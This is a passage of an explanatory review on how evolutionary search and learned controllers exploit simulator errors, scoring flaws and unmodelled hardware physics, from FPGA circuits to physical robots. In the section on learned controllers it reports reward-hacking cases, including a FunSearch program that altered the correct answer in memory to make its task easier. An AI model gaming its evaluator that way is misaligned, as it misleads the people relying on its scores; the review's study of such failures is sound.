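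*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that collects 26 more cases from across machine learning, also separates exploits of the score from exploits of the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Punch's carbon atoms could fit either category. Lehman and colleagues class that case as a badly specified fitness measure because the energy formula supplied the fitness, but the formula was also the simulator, and it was false at zero distance. In another of their cases, which fits neither category well, some digital organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the inputs of a test environment, which exploited the test rather than an error in the physics.

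The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator bugs and reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole in the reward) as separate faults. When a behaviour looks impossible, the book suggests checking whether a simple scripted controller can reproduce it. Another option is to run the design in a second simulator. For reward hacking, the book suggests looking for a loophole in the reward and recording the task's real aims separately from the training score.

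Using separate scores to train robots and to choose among them does little about bad physics if both scores come from the same simulator. In *Debate2Create* (2025), several language models debate a robot's body and the reward used to train it, and a separate, fixed score determines the winner. The fixed score can expose a robot that has found a loophole in its training reward. But a robot that used an error in the simulated contact physics to bounce along would cover more ground in the simulator and score higher on both.

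### Why selection amplifies error

For any design, one can write

simulated score = real score + error

where the error is positive if the simulator flatters the design. An evolutionary algorithm sees only the sum. A design can come out on top because it is good, because the simulator overrates it, or through some of each, so choosing the highest sum favours large positive errors along with large real scores. The simulator may be right on average over all designs and still overrate the winner.

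Take some made-up but plausible numbers. A program generates gaits at random, and on the real robot they would cover 500 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 100 mm. The simulator's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 50 mm, and have nothing to do with how good the gait is. If both follow a bell curve, the share of a winner's lead over the average that comes from error is, on average,

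50² / (100² + 50²) = 0.2

So a fifth of the lead is false. The best of 100 gaits will score about 780 mm in simulation and cover about 725 mm in reality. The best of 100,000 will score about 990 mm and cover about 890 mm. The gap between simulation and reality nearly doubles, but the larger search still finds a much better robot. When errors are small and spread evenly over the designs, more searching is worthwhile and the main harm is an inflated score. If the simulator overrated every gait by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the search would still pick the best gait it tested.

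Now add a bug that adds 1,000 mm to the simulated distance and nothing to the real one, and suppose that one design in 10,000 triggers it. The probability that a search of n random designs finds the bug at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one design in 10,000 exploits a bug in the simulator, a search of 100 designs has about a 1% chance of including at least one that does. For a search of 100,000 designs, the chance is 99.995%, and about ten of the designs will exploit the bug. Those designs will all outscore the ones that don't, so one of them will win.

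| Designs tried | Errors in the simulator | Winner's simulated distance (mm) | Winner's real distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | small | 780 | 725 |
| 100,000 | small | 990 | 890 |
| 100,000 | small, plus the rare bug | 1,670 | 635 |

A search of 100 designs will usually miss the bug and produce a robot that covers about 725 mm. A search of 100,000 designs produces one that covers about 635 mm, because only the ten designs that trigger the bug have a chance of being selected. In effect, the larger search picks the best of ten designs instead of the best of 100,000. An engineer who tested the simulator on a few dozen gaits would probably find it accurate and have no warning of this problem.

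Most of the differences between evolution and random sampling make a simulator's errors more harmful. Offspring resemble their parents, so a single design that triggers a bug can fill the population with its descendants. If designs with the bug leave twice as many offspring as the others and always pass it on, one such design in a population of 100 will become a majority in about seven generations. Crossover can then combine the bug with other traits that raise the score. When an error grows gradually, as it does with twitching, selection leads the population towards it, whereas random sampling would have to find a fast twitch by luck.

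However, a search that starts among sensible designs and improves them in small steps may settle on a good one before it reaches a bug. The figure of one design in 10,000 applies to designs drawn at random, and the odds for a particular search could be much better or worse. Feldt's search found the overflow almost immediately, perhaps because many of its early random controllers braked far too hard.

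### More optimisation, worse robots

The arithmetic shows that more optimisation in simulation can produce a worse robot. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) tested whether this happens in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*. They placed 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 cm across, in an arena of 4.91 m² with two black circles on the floor. The robots had four minutes to gather on either circle. The score was the share of the swarm on the more crowded circle at the end.

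Each robot ran a copy of the same neural network, which had 50 adjustable numbers. The evolutionary algorithm, EvoStick, kept a population of 100 networks and tested each one ten times in simulation. It then kept the best 20 unchanged, replaced the other 80 with mutated copies of those 20, and repeated this for 256 iterations. Birattari and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times. They saved the best network from each run at iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256, and tested each saved network once more in simulation and once on the real robots, for a total of 120 real trials. Software loaded the networks, drove the robots to random starting positions and computed the scores, which left little room for the experimenters to influence the result.

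Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality, and both changes were statistically significant at the 95% level. The last three-quarters of the computation, about 192,000 simulated trials in each run, had made the real swarm worse. The later networks really were better in the simulator, because their scores there came from fresh trials, in which a network that had only been lucky during the search would have lost its advantage.

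Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, where a model trained for too long starts to fit accidents of its training data and does worse on new data. Overdesign can happen without an obvious bug in the simulator. Early in a search, many changes improve the robot both in the simulator and in the world. As these run out, more of the remaining gains come from fitting details that exist only in the simulator, and some of those changes make the real robot perform worse. The obvious remedy is to stop the search early, but nobody knows in advance when to stop. The experiment covered one method and one task, and Birattari and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

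A larger experiment from the same Brussels laboratory compared design methods while keeping the amount of simulation fixed. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues gave 20 e-pucks five missions, including gathering on a black area, simple foraging and passing through a gate in the right direction. They evolved neural networks with EvoStick and eight versions of more sophisticated algorithms (CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT). Each of the nine methods ran ten times on each mission with a budget of 200,000 simulations per run, which produced 450 networks to test on real robots. All the methods added noise to the simulation and varied the starting conditions, the usual precautions against the reality gap.

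Hasselmann and colleagues included two baselines. The first was a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn for a random time. The second, Chocolate, was also an automatic design method and had the same simulation budget. But it could only combine and tune six ready-made behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards light, and six ready-made conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor.

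In simulation, all nine neural-network methods did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences between the nine also disappeared, so choosing the best one in simulation would not have improved performance on the real robots.

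The random walk performed about the same in simulation and on real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it. That is a fair reading, but a random walk also depends little on a simulator's accuracy. The clearest physical discrepancy was that simulated robots slid off each other and off the walls, while real ones got stuck. The real robots also differed slightly from one another, which disrupted the circular paths that some networks relied on in simulation. Neither problem would much affect a random walk, because its controller turns the robot for a random time after every bump.

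This experiment shows that, with the same simulator, robots and budget, the drop in performance from simulation to reality depends on what the search is free to change. Chocolate had far fewer ways to fit the simulator's errors. It also used behaviours written by people who knew the robots, and the experiment cannot fully separate this advantage from the effect of the smaller range of designs. The experiment does not show that stronger optimisation does worse, because the more sophisticated algorithms had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in simulation and did about as well as EvoStick in reality.

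### Learned controllers and language-model designers

Any method that keeps whatever scores well in a simulator, evolutionary or not, selects for the same sum of real score and error. Several of the cases that Dharna and colleagues describe involve reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single controller by trial and error to earn more reward. In one case from 2020, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine, with boxes, ramps and walls that they could move. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

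Some newer simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a model on the video game Doom, then used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller inside it to avoid fireballs. In some attempts, the controller scored well by moving in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting or made fireballs fade as they formed, which doesn't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can lead a learned model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. A programmer can correct an ordinary physics engine by finding and fixing the faulty line of code, but a learned model's errors can't be traced to a line of code, and they are likely to be worst where the recordings are sparse.

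Researchers have also used language models to propose robot bodies, which a physics engine then scores. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), for example, has a language model propose soft robots and tests them in MuJoCo on tasks such as pushing a button or opening a drawer. There is less evidence that these language models exploit physics engines. The physics-engine cases in *AI Finds A Way* all concern learned controllers.

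*When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) warns that its own robot-design system, Auto-Robotist, might find bodies that exploit simulator artefacts, but it does not report a case. In its larger tasks, the search tests 1,000 soft-robot bodies in total, in generations of 25. A language model proposes 15 of the bodies in each generation, and ordinary mutation produces the other ten.

A language model could plausibly make exploits rarer or more common. It was trained on text about real machines and may propose fairly conventional bodies, which would keep the search in the range where the simulator is most accurate. But Auto-Robotist keeps a library of design rules learned from earlier results. If a body scored well because of a contact error, a rule about good legs drawn from that result could enter the library and influence every later proposal.

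Language models have exploited other kinds of evaluator. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolves computer programs by having a language model write variations on the best ones so far. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that one program located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. Sensible training data did not prevent that, and a designer can exploit errors in a physics engine that are much harder to spot in the code.

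## Circuits evolved on real hardware

Electronic circuits provide the clearest evidence that designs evolved in hardware can come to depend on effects that simulators leave out. A new robot body can take hours to build, but a reconfigurable chip becomes a new circuit within seconds, so a search can run hundreds of thousands of physical tests.

### A chip that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit the user can change by loading new data. It contains a grid of small cells joined by wires. Each cell computes a logic function of its inputs, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Bits in the chip's memory set electronic switches that determine which function each cell computes and where its inputs come from. Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995) gives the example of a cell with two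 inputs. The inputs can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so four bits, one for the output in each case, can specify any of the 16 possible functions. The bits for all the cells together describe a complete circuit, and an evolutionary algorithm can use them directly as a genome.

Each cell consists of a few transistors. A transistor can carry any current from almost nothing up to its maximum, but digital designers treat it as a switch that is either on or off. They follow strict rules to keep this simplification accurate. For example, they usually add a clock, a regular pulse that makes each part of the circuit wait until the signals reaching it have settled at 0 or 1. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, argue that evolution in hardware can do without such rules because it scores the behaviour of the real circuit, so no simplified model has to stay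 accurate. They expected the resulting circuits to use signal delays, interference between wires and other effects that designers work to suppress.

### Telling two tones apart

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the best-known test of this idea. The experiment used an early version of the Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner and let each cell connect just to its four nearest neighbours. Each cell needed 18 bits, so the genome had 1,800 bits. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

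The task was to tell apart two square waves, which are voltages that jump between high and low. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). The output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one wave and a steady 0 volts for the other.

Thompson's circuit had to tell two tones apart without a clock, which would have made the task easy by letting it count ticks between one jump in the signal and the next. It also had no resistor and capacitor, which could have kept time because together they charge at a known rate. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought that 100 cells could not do the task.

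The search began with 50 random strings of bits. To score one, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

| k₁ΣI₁ − k₁₀ΣI₁₀ |

where ΣI₁ is the sum of the five integrator readings for the 1 kHz tone, ΣI₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, and k₁ and k₁₀ are nearly equal constants. Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small differences in how the integrator measured the two tones gave such useless circuits a score, and the search could not get past them. The vertical bars make the result positive, so it did not matter which tone produced the high voltage.

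This formula rewards any difference between the average voltages, however small. Earlier experiments, in which the score depended only on whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, had failed.

The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, using crossover 70% of the time and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

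| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 V for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
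| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the cells could switch between 0 and 1, and at generation 2,550 the output followed patterns that made no sense as digital signals. The cells were evidently acting as small groups of transistors that amplify a continuously varying voltage, rather than as logic gates. The evidence that the final circuit was still analogue inside is less direct. Its output was cleanly digital because the fitness function rewarded that, so Thompson inferred the analogue behaviour from the earlier waveforms.

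### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the final circuit used, Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. Only about half of the wiring and cells lay on such a path. He then wrote a program that fixed the output of a randomly chosen cell at 0 or 1 and retested the circuit. The program released the cell if the circuit did worse, left it fixed otherwise, and then tried another. A few cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, though fixing all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. For those, Thompson watched the output for several minutes after each change on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time.

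He could fix 68 of the 100 cells without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Some of the remaining 32 were not on any path to the output. When he fixed one of these in the top left corner, the output showed stray pulses or changed slightly late. Fixing another, towards the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit even though that cell's output was not connected to anything.

Two working signals passed through the most important of these cells on their way to other cells. Only the output of its own logic function was unconnected. Retellings sometimes say these cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, which is misleading for this one. It is easier to imagine a cell's activity disturbing a wire that runs through it than a wire on the far side of the chip.

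The experiment showed that the unconnected cells affected the output, but not how. Thompson thought it was probably through a very local interaction between neighbouring cells, and suggested the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. For example, a cell that switches draws a pulse of current, which can slightly lower the voltage of the cells beside it.

How the circuit measured time is also uncertain. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), report that it relied on a subtle analogue property that changed the circuit's internal delays according to the input frequency. They suggest this may have been parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of a small charge between any two neighbouring conductors, but nobody could probe the individual cells to check.

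The small number of working cells may be partly a by-product of the search. A mutation in an unused cell does no harm, so a circuit with few working cells is more likely to have offspring that still work. Thompson had found earlier that evolution can favour such designs even when they score no higher than others.

### Temperature and position

The circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. At 31.2°C, it could tell the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones apart with a comfortable margin. The output stayed at 5 V for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 V for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, with a gradual change in between. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had been exposed to during evolution. But when Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began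 to drop briefly to 0 V. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to pulse up to 5 V.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest string lost about 7% of its score. The score measured the difference between two average voltages, so this was roughly equivalent to a 5 V difference shrinking to 4.65 V. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations there, the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its fittest member did worse, but another worked perfectly.

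These results are milder than the usual account of them. Layzell (1998), for instance, wrote in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the circuit failed to work on another chip or another area of the same chip. Thompson measured a loss of 7%, which would be a failure for an engineer who needed a perfect output, but the circuit still largely worked. His 1997 paper does not report a test on a second chip. It suggests that the circuit might fail there, since no two chips have exactly the same delays, and proposes evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once to prevent this.

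### A circuit that needed an oscilloscope

FPGAs are hard to study because measuring instruments cannot reach inside them. Layzell therefore built the evolvable motherboard, whose roughly 1,500 electronic switches could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. An experimenter could measure the voltage anywhere between the components, but not inside the switch chips.

His first task for it was a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. The search could use two transistors and a 2.8 V supply. It tested each circuit with 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order and rewarded output voltages that were higher for low inputs than for high ones. For about 2,000 generations it found nothing useful. Then a circuit scored slightly above zero, and about 50 generations later the gate was nearly perfect.

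The circuit worked even though it had no connection to the 0 V line, which seemed to leave the current through its transistors with nowhere to go. Layzell found that its only route to 0 V ran through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope had a resistance of 10 million ohms, which still let a minute current through, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged it.

Here the mechanism is well established. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in a standard circuit simulator once a resistor took the oscilloscope's place. The gate did not depend on anything peculiar to its transistors either, since it scored almost the same when Layzell swapped them for others. The circuit relied on a single unmodelled effect, and adding that effect to the model was enough to reproduce its behaviour. (A later gate, evolved with ten transistors available, used eight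 of them and did not need the oscilloscope.)

Layzell could also explain how another gate had improved. He started that search from a poor design of his own, and its score tripled over 470 generations. Each switch had a resistance of at least 50 ohms, which designers would normally consider a nuisance. The evolved circuit used all its spare connections as parallel routes to 0 V, which lowered the total resistance where that helped.

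### Oscillators that nobody could explain

Bird and Layzell describe a harder task for the same board, which was to produce a signal that repeated 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the timing of such an oscillator with a resistor and a capacitor. Layzell's search could use ten transistors but no capacitors.

A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so a score based only on oscillation would have been zero for nearly every early circuit. Layzell's formula therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise:

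fitness = a + k(f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

In this formula, a is the amplitude of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and lower for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target of 25 kHz, and k is a constant. At frequencies of 60 Hz or less, the score depended only on a. Layzell added that cut-off because the mains supply in Britain hums at 50 Hz, and he did not want to reward circuits for picking up the hum.

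Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, each producing an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target frequency.

Researchers examined a typical evolved oscillator but could not work out how it kept time. Replacing its transistors with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%. A simulated version did not oscillate, even with all the parasitic capacitance they expected the real circuit to have.

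The change in frequency shows that the circuit depended on the particular transistors. Transistors of the same type vary a great deal. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common model whose current gain can be anywhere from 200 to 800. Engineers conventionally add components to make a circuit insensitive to such differences, but the fitness formula did not reward that.

The failed simulation shows only that the model lacked something important or had a wrong value. Bird and Layzell thought the programmable switches were almost certainly involved. The switches contain transistors and have a little capacitance and inductance, but probes could reach only their inputs and outputs. This explanation is reasonable but remains unconfirmed.

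### The radio and the soldering iron

Some other circuits in the oscillator experiment scored well without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed weak outputs, between 10 and 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The signals were apparently steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

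Such a receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which served as the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board and fell again if that person was earthed, which confirmed that the input was extremely sensitive. The evidence for radio signals from the computers is more circumstantial. Bird and Layzell write that this "seems" to be what happened, and they do not describe switching the computers off to see whether the signal disappeared.

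The "evolved radio" circuits picked up interference and passed it on in place of the signal they were supposed to generate. They did not tune in to a station or decode anything, though the name has encouraged people to imagine more. They also failed Layzell's standard for an oscillator. The scoring was partly at fault, because it rewarded amplified noise and checked steadiness over too short a time. But the search could exploit that flaw only because there were radio waves in the room. Layzell had foreseen interference from the mains and excluded it, but interference from the computers got through. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced a new sensor like this one.

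Some of the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings in a different way. They ran normally until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and then they stopped, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering of the mains. Apparently, disconnecting the iron caused a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage that stopped them. The circuits didn't need the iron to run, because after reloading they worked whether it was on or off.

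When reloaded, the circuit started only if the program set the board's switches in the same order as it had during evolution. It did not oscillate when they were set in a different order, even though they ended up in the same positions. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original order left some electric charge in a particular place. If so, the disturbance from the soldering iron may have knocked the circuit out of a state that only the right starting sequence could restore. They did not find the charge, but the test clearly showed that the order mattered, so even a complete wiring diagram would not have been enough to rebuild a working circuit.

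### Evolved circuits on a modern chip

For about two decades, nobody could easily repeat Thompson's FPGA work, because Xilinx had stopped making the XC6200 series and manufacturers no longer published what each bit in a configuration file did. Hobbyists and researchers later worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the chip to evolve clockless circuits on a block of 96 cells.

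The researchers first measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a loop in which each cell triggers the next, and loaded it onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Any circuit that relies on exact delays would have to tolerate differences of this size.

The next task was to evolve a circuit that produced a set number of pulses in one second. In a population of 50, the best circuit reached the maximum score after about 75 generations. But its pulses were irregular, and the count could be off by as much as 100 from one measurement to the next.

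Whitley and colleagues loaded this circuit onto three other iCE40 chips. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, with a completely different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 V, and the normal behaviour came back as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start working again.

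This is much stronger evidence of dependence on one chip than Thompson's move within a chip, although it comes from one circuit that was unsteady to begin with. Whitley and colleagues did not identify the physical cause. They present the oscillator as a reproduction of one that Thompson evolved in 1995, but Thompson's was a simulation of 100 logic gates with fixed random delays of 1 to 5 nanoseconds, and it stopped working properly when he changed the delays. Their circuit is therefore better described as a new result on hardware. In 2021 they were still working on the tone discriminator, for which each experiment takes far longer. Whitley's *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks* (2024) turns to neural networks on FPGAs, which suit them because they are fast and use little power.

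### Circuits that steered robots

Before he evolved the tone discriminator, Thompson evolved a circuit to control a robot called Mr Chips. The robot was 46 cm across and 63 cm high, with two driven wheels and two sonar sensors, one pointing left and one right. It had to keep moving and stay away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena.

In Thompson's design, the raw sonar echo signals went straight into one small circuit whose outputs switched the motors on and off. A conventional controller would have separate circuits to time the echoes, choose a speed for each wheel and send suitable pulses to the motors. The core of Thompson's circuit was a table of 32 bits. The table took four inputs, the two echo signals and the circuit's two previous outputs, and stored two output bits for each of the 16 possible input combinations. Evolution set the 32 bits, the speed of a clock, and whether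 each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

This evolution took place only partly on a real robot. The circuit and the motors were real, but the wheels spun in the air. A computer measured their speed, calculated how the robot would have moved across the arena, and generated the sonar echoes it would have received. The simulation included noise based on measurements of the real sensors and motors. Each of the 30 controllers in a generation had four 30-second trials, and its worst score counted. After 35 generations, the best controllers kept Mr Chips away from the walls in the simulation, and also when Thompson put the robot on the floor of a real arena.

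The good transfer suggests that the controllers did not rely much on errors in the simulated arena. It is harder to say whether the circuit used unmodelled effects. Thompson argued that no software could reproduce the circuit, because the behaviour of a signal that changes just as the clock ticks can depend on fine details of the hardware.

In control experiments, Thompson and colleagues made every signal wait for the clock, and all three runs failed. When they instead let every signal pass straight through, three runs produced recognisable wall avoidance, but of much lower quality. The freedom to mix the two kinds of timing clearly helped. But the clock in the controller they analysed ticked only nine times a second, and the echoes lasted for milliseconds. An ordinary model of the 32-bit table might therefore have steered the robot just as well, but nobody compared it with the circuit.

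Garvie, Flascher and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). Their chip, with an array of 256 configurable transistors, controlled a small wheeled robot with a deliberately poor camera. As with Mr Chips, the circuit was real during evolution and the robot was simulated. The circuits evolved first to avoid obstacles, then to approach a red and black target as well, and finally to find the target among obstacles that often hid it. All ten runs succeeded at every stage. When the researchers tested a controller from each stage on the real robot, the controllers scored between 93% and 96% of their simulated results.

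The researchers then repeated the search with other kinds of controller. When the signals bypassed the transistors, so that the chip could only route inputs to outputs, every run failed. Simulated units that switched at a threshold failed too. Both lack internal dynamics, meaning that their output depends only on the present input. An array of simulated units with internal dynamics learned to avoid obstacles in five runs out of ten. Simplified versions of the evolved transistor circuits drove the robot differently from the originals, which is indirect evidence that the full circuits used subtle electrical behaviour.

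However, a small neural network simulated in software, with its own dynamics and a structure chosen to suit the task, avoided obstacles in all ten runs. The real transistors made the search faster, taking about 600 generations compared with an average of about 1,800 for the network, but the robot could evidently avoid obstacles without any physical effect that a simulation leaves out.

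## Robots that evolve or rebuild their bodies in the real world

Researchers have evolved whole robots on real hardware several times, and some scored well in ways nobody had planned. But the evidence that these robots relied on unmodelled effects is much weaker than the evidence for circuits. Unplugging the oscilloscope and then simulating it showed what Layzell's NOT gate depended on, but robot experiments seldom include checks like these. The researchers mostly wanted a machine that worked, and because evolving it on hardware did not require an accurate simulation, they had none to compare it with.

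### The winged robot

Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin (2002), in *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution*, tried to evolve flapping on a real robot. Sample (2002), in *Winged robot learns to fly*, describes the robot's metre-long wings, made of balsa wood and plastic film. Small motors could twist the wings or move them up, down, forwards and backwards. The robot could slide up and down two vertical rods, and an elastic band held it up at the start of each test. A movement detector measured how much lift it produced.

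The body stayed the same, and the search varied only the commands to the wings. A computer sent 20 commands a second, each of which either moved the wings slightly or did nothing. It then paired the sequences that had produced the most lift and swapped commands between them to make the next generation.

The first sequences only made the robot twitch. Some later ones raised it by making it stand on its wing tips. A news story that I. M. Esperto (2002) reposted on a pilots' forum as *I believe I can fly* adds that the robot later climbed onto objects accidentally left nearby. After three hours the search had found a flapping motion. The wings turned 90 degrees before rising, so they presumably met little air resistance on the way up, and turned flat again before pushing down. The robot never took off because its motors were too weak.

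The robot exploited a fault in the score by standing on its wing tips. The detector evidently registered that the body had risen, whether or not the air was holding it up. A simulated robot with the same score and a solid floor could have done the same.

Climbing on the objects is closer to the case of the evolved radio, because the score depended on something in the room that was not supposed to be part of the experiment. A simulated room would have contained only what a programmer put there. However, the physics was ordinary, so any simulator could have reproduced the climb once someone added the objects.

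This part of the story is also an anecdote. Sample mentions the wing tips but not the objects, and the news story cites *New Scientist*, which published Sample's article. Neither account includes the number of tests or how often the robot climbed on anything. Three hours at 20 commands a second allows at most 216,000 commands, and each test used a sequence of commands, so there were far fewer tests.

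### Gaits for a robot with nine legs

*Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot*, by Zykov, Bongard and Lipson, is much more detailed. Their 2004 robot weighed 9 kg and had three sections in a row, each connected to the next by six air-powered pistons. Its nine legs were rigid, so it could walk only by shifting and tilting the sections. A good gait for such a machine is very hard to guess, so the researchers left the gait entirely to evolution.

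The robot's body was fixed. It had 24 on/off valves, two for each piston. The genome set each valve's starting state and when it switched during a repeating cycle. All the valves shared one cycle length, between 0.25 and 2.5 seconds. The robot used no sensors to adjust its steps. An overhead camera measured how far a red ball on one of the front feet had moved after five seconds. The pistons retracted before and after each test, which presumably stopped the robot from scoring by stretching out.

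The researchers ran the search twice on the robot, with populations of 30. The first run took 750 trials and two and a half hours, and the second took 490 trials and two hours. The fastest gait, from the first run, reached 28 cm/s. In this gait, the robot threw its front and rear sections forward while most of its weight was on its two middle feet, then brought the middle section up to join them.

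This gait used the robot's momentum, so at some points in the cycle the robot could not have stopped safely. Sensors on the feet showed that it was in an unstable position 1.3% of the time with this gait, and 5.5% of the time with the least stable gait measured. Both figures are minimums, because the sensors could count a foot as touching the floor when it was up to 6 mm above it.

Every physics engine includes momentum, so it is not an unmodelled effect. Zykov and colleagues also ran evolution 50 times on a simulated version of the robot, and the best of those gaits relied on momentum too. But they did not match the simulated masses, friction and pistons to the real ones, or report running the physical gaits in the simulator. The real gaits may well have been tuned to details such as the springiness of compressed air and the time valves take to open, though no result from the experiment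 confirms or excludes this.

The two runs produced qualitatively different gaits, which Zykov and colleagues took as a sign that more runs would find others. The runs show that evolution on this robot can find a fast gait in an afternoon, but two are too few to establish what kind of gait it usually finds.

Another experiment evolved the controller of a small indoor airship on the airship itself. *Evolving Vision-based Flying Robots* (2002) reports that the airship learned to steer round a textured room using only a camera, and that its controllers exploited its shape and its interaction with its surroundings. They may well have used an unmodelled effect, since few simulators would reproduce the air currents that an airship drifts on. But the result doesn't show that they did, because a controller can exploit a robot's shape without needing anything that a decent model would leave out. The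 same doubt applies to the circuit that steered Thompson's wheeled robot.

### A robot arm that built 500 designs

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida let the body vary as well. A robot arm, which they called the mother robot, built robots by hot-gluing motorised plastic cubes and plain wooden ones together. Each gene described one building step, specifying how to turn the half-built robot, which cube to add and where to glue it. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured its speed over four or eight seconds. People took the robots apart afterwards so the arm could reuse the cubes.

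Each of the five experiments ran for ten generations of ten designs. The arm built the robots successfully in about 96% of trials, and a failed build scored zero. The speeds in the table are averages for the best three designs in a generation.

| Ground | What could vary | Tests of each design | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Body and motor commands | 5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
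| Carpet | Body and motor commands | 3 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | Body only | 1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | Body and motor commands | 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam, with human help | Body only | 1 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The third experiment is the most informative about bodies because every motor received the same fixed command, so the doubling in speed had to come from changes to the body. Comparing the experiments with each other is harder. The motors in the third always swung as far as they could, which probably gave it a faster start than the second, and the last experiment began with designs that had done well in the earlier ones.

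The scores were so noisy that designs passed unchanged into the next generation often scored differently the second time. To reduce the noise in the second experiment, the arm built each design three times, swapping the motors between builds, and the median score counted. This should also have disadvantaged any design that suited only one particular motor.

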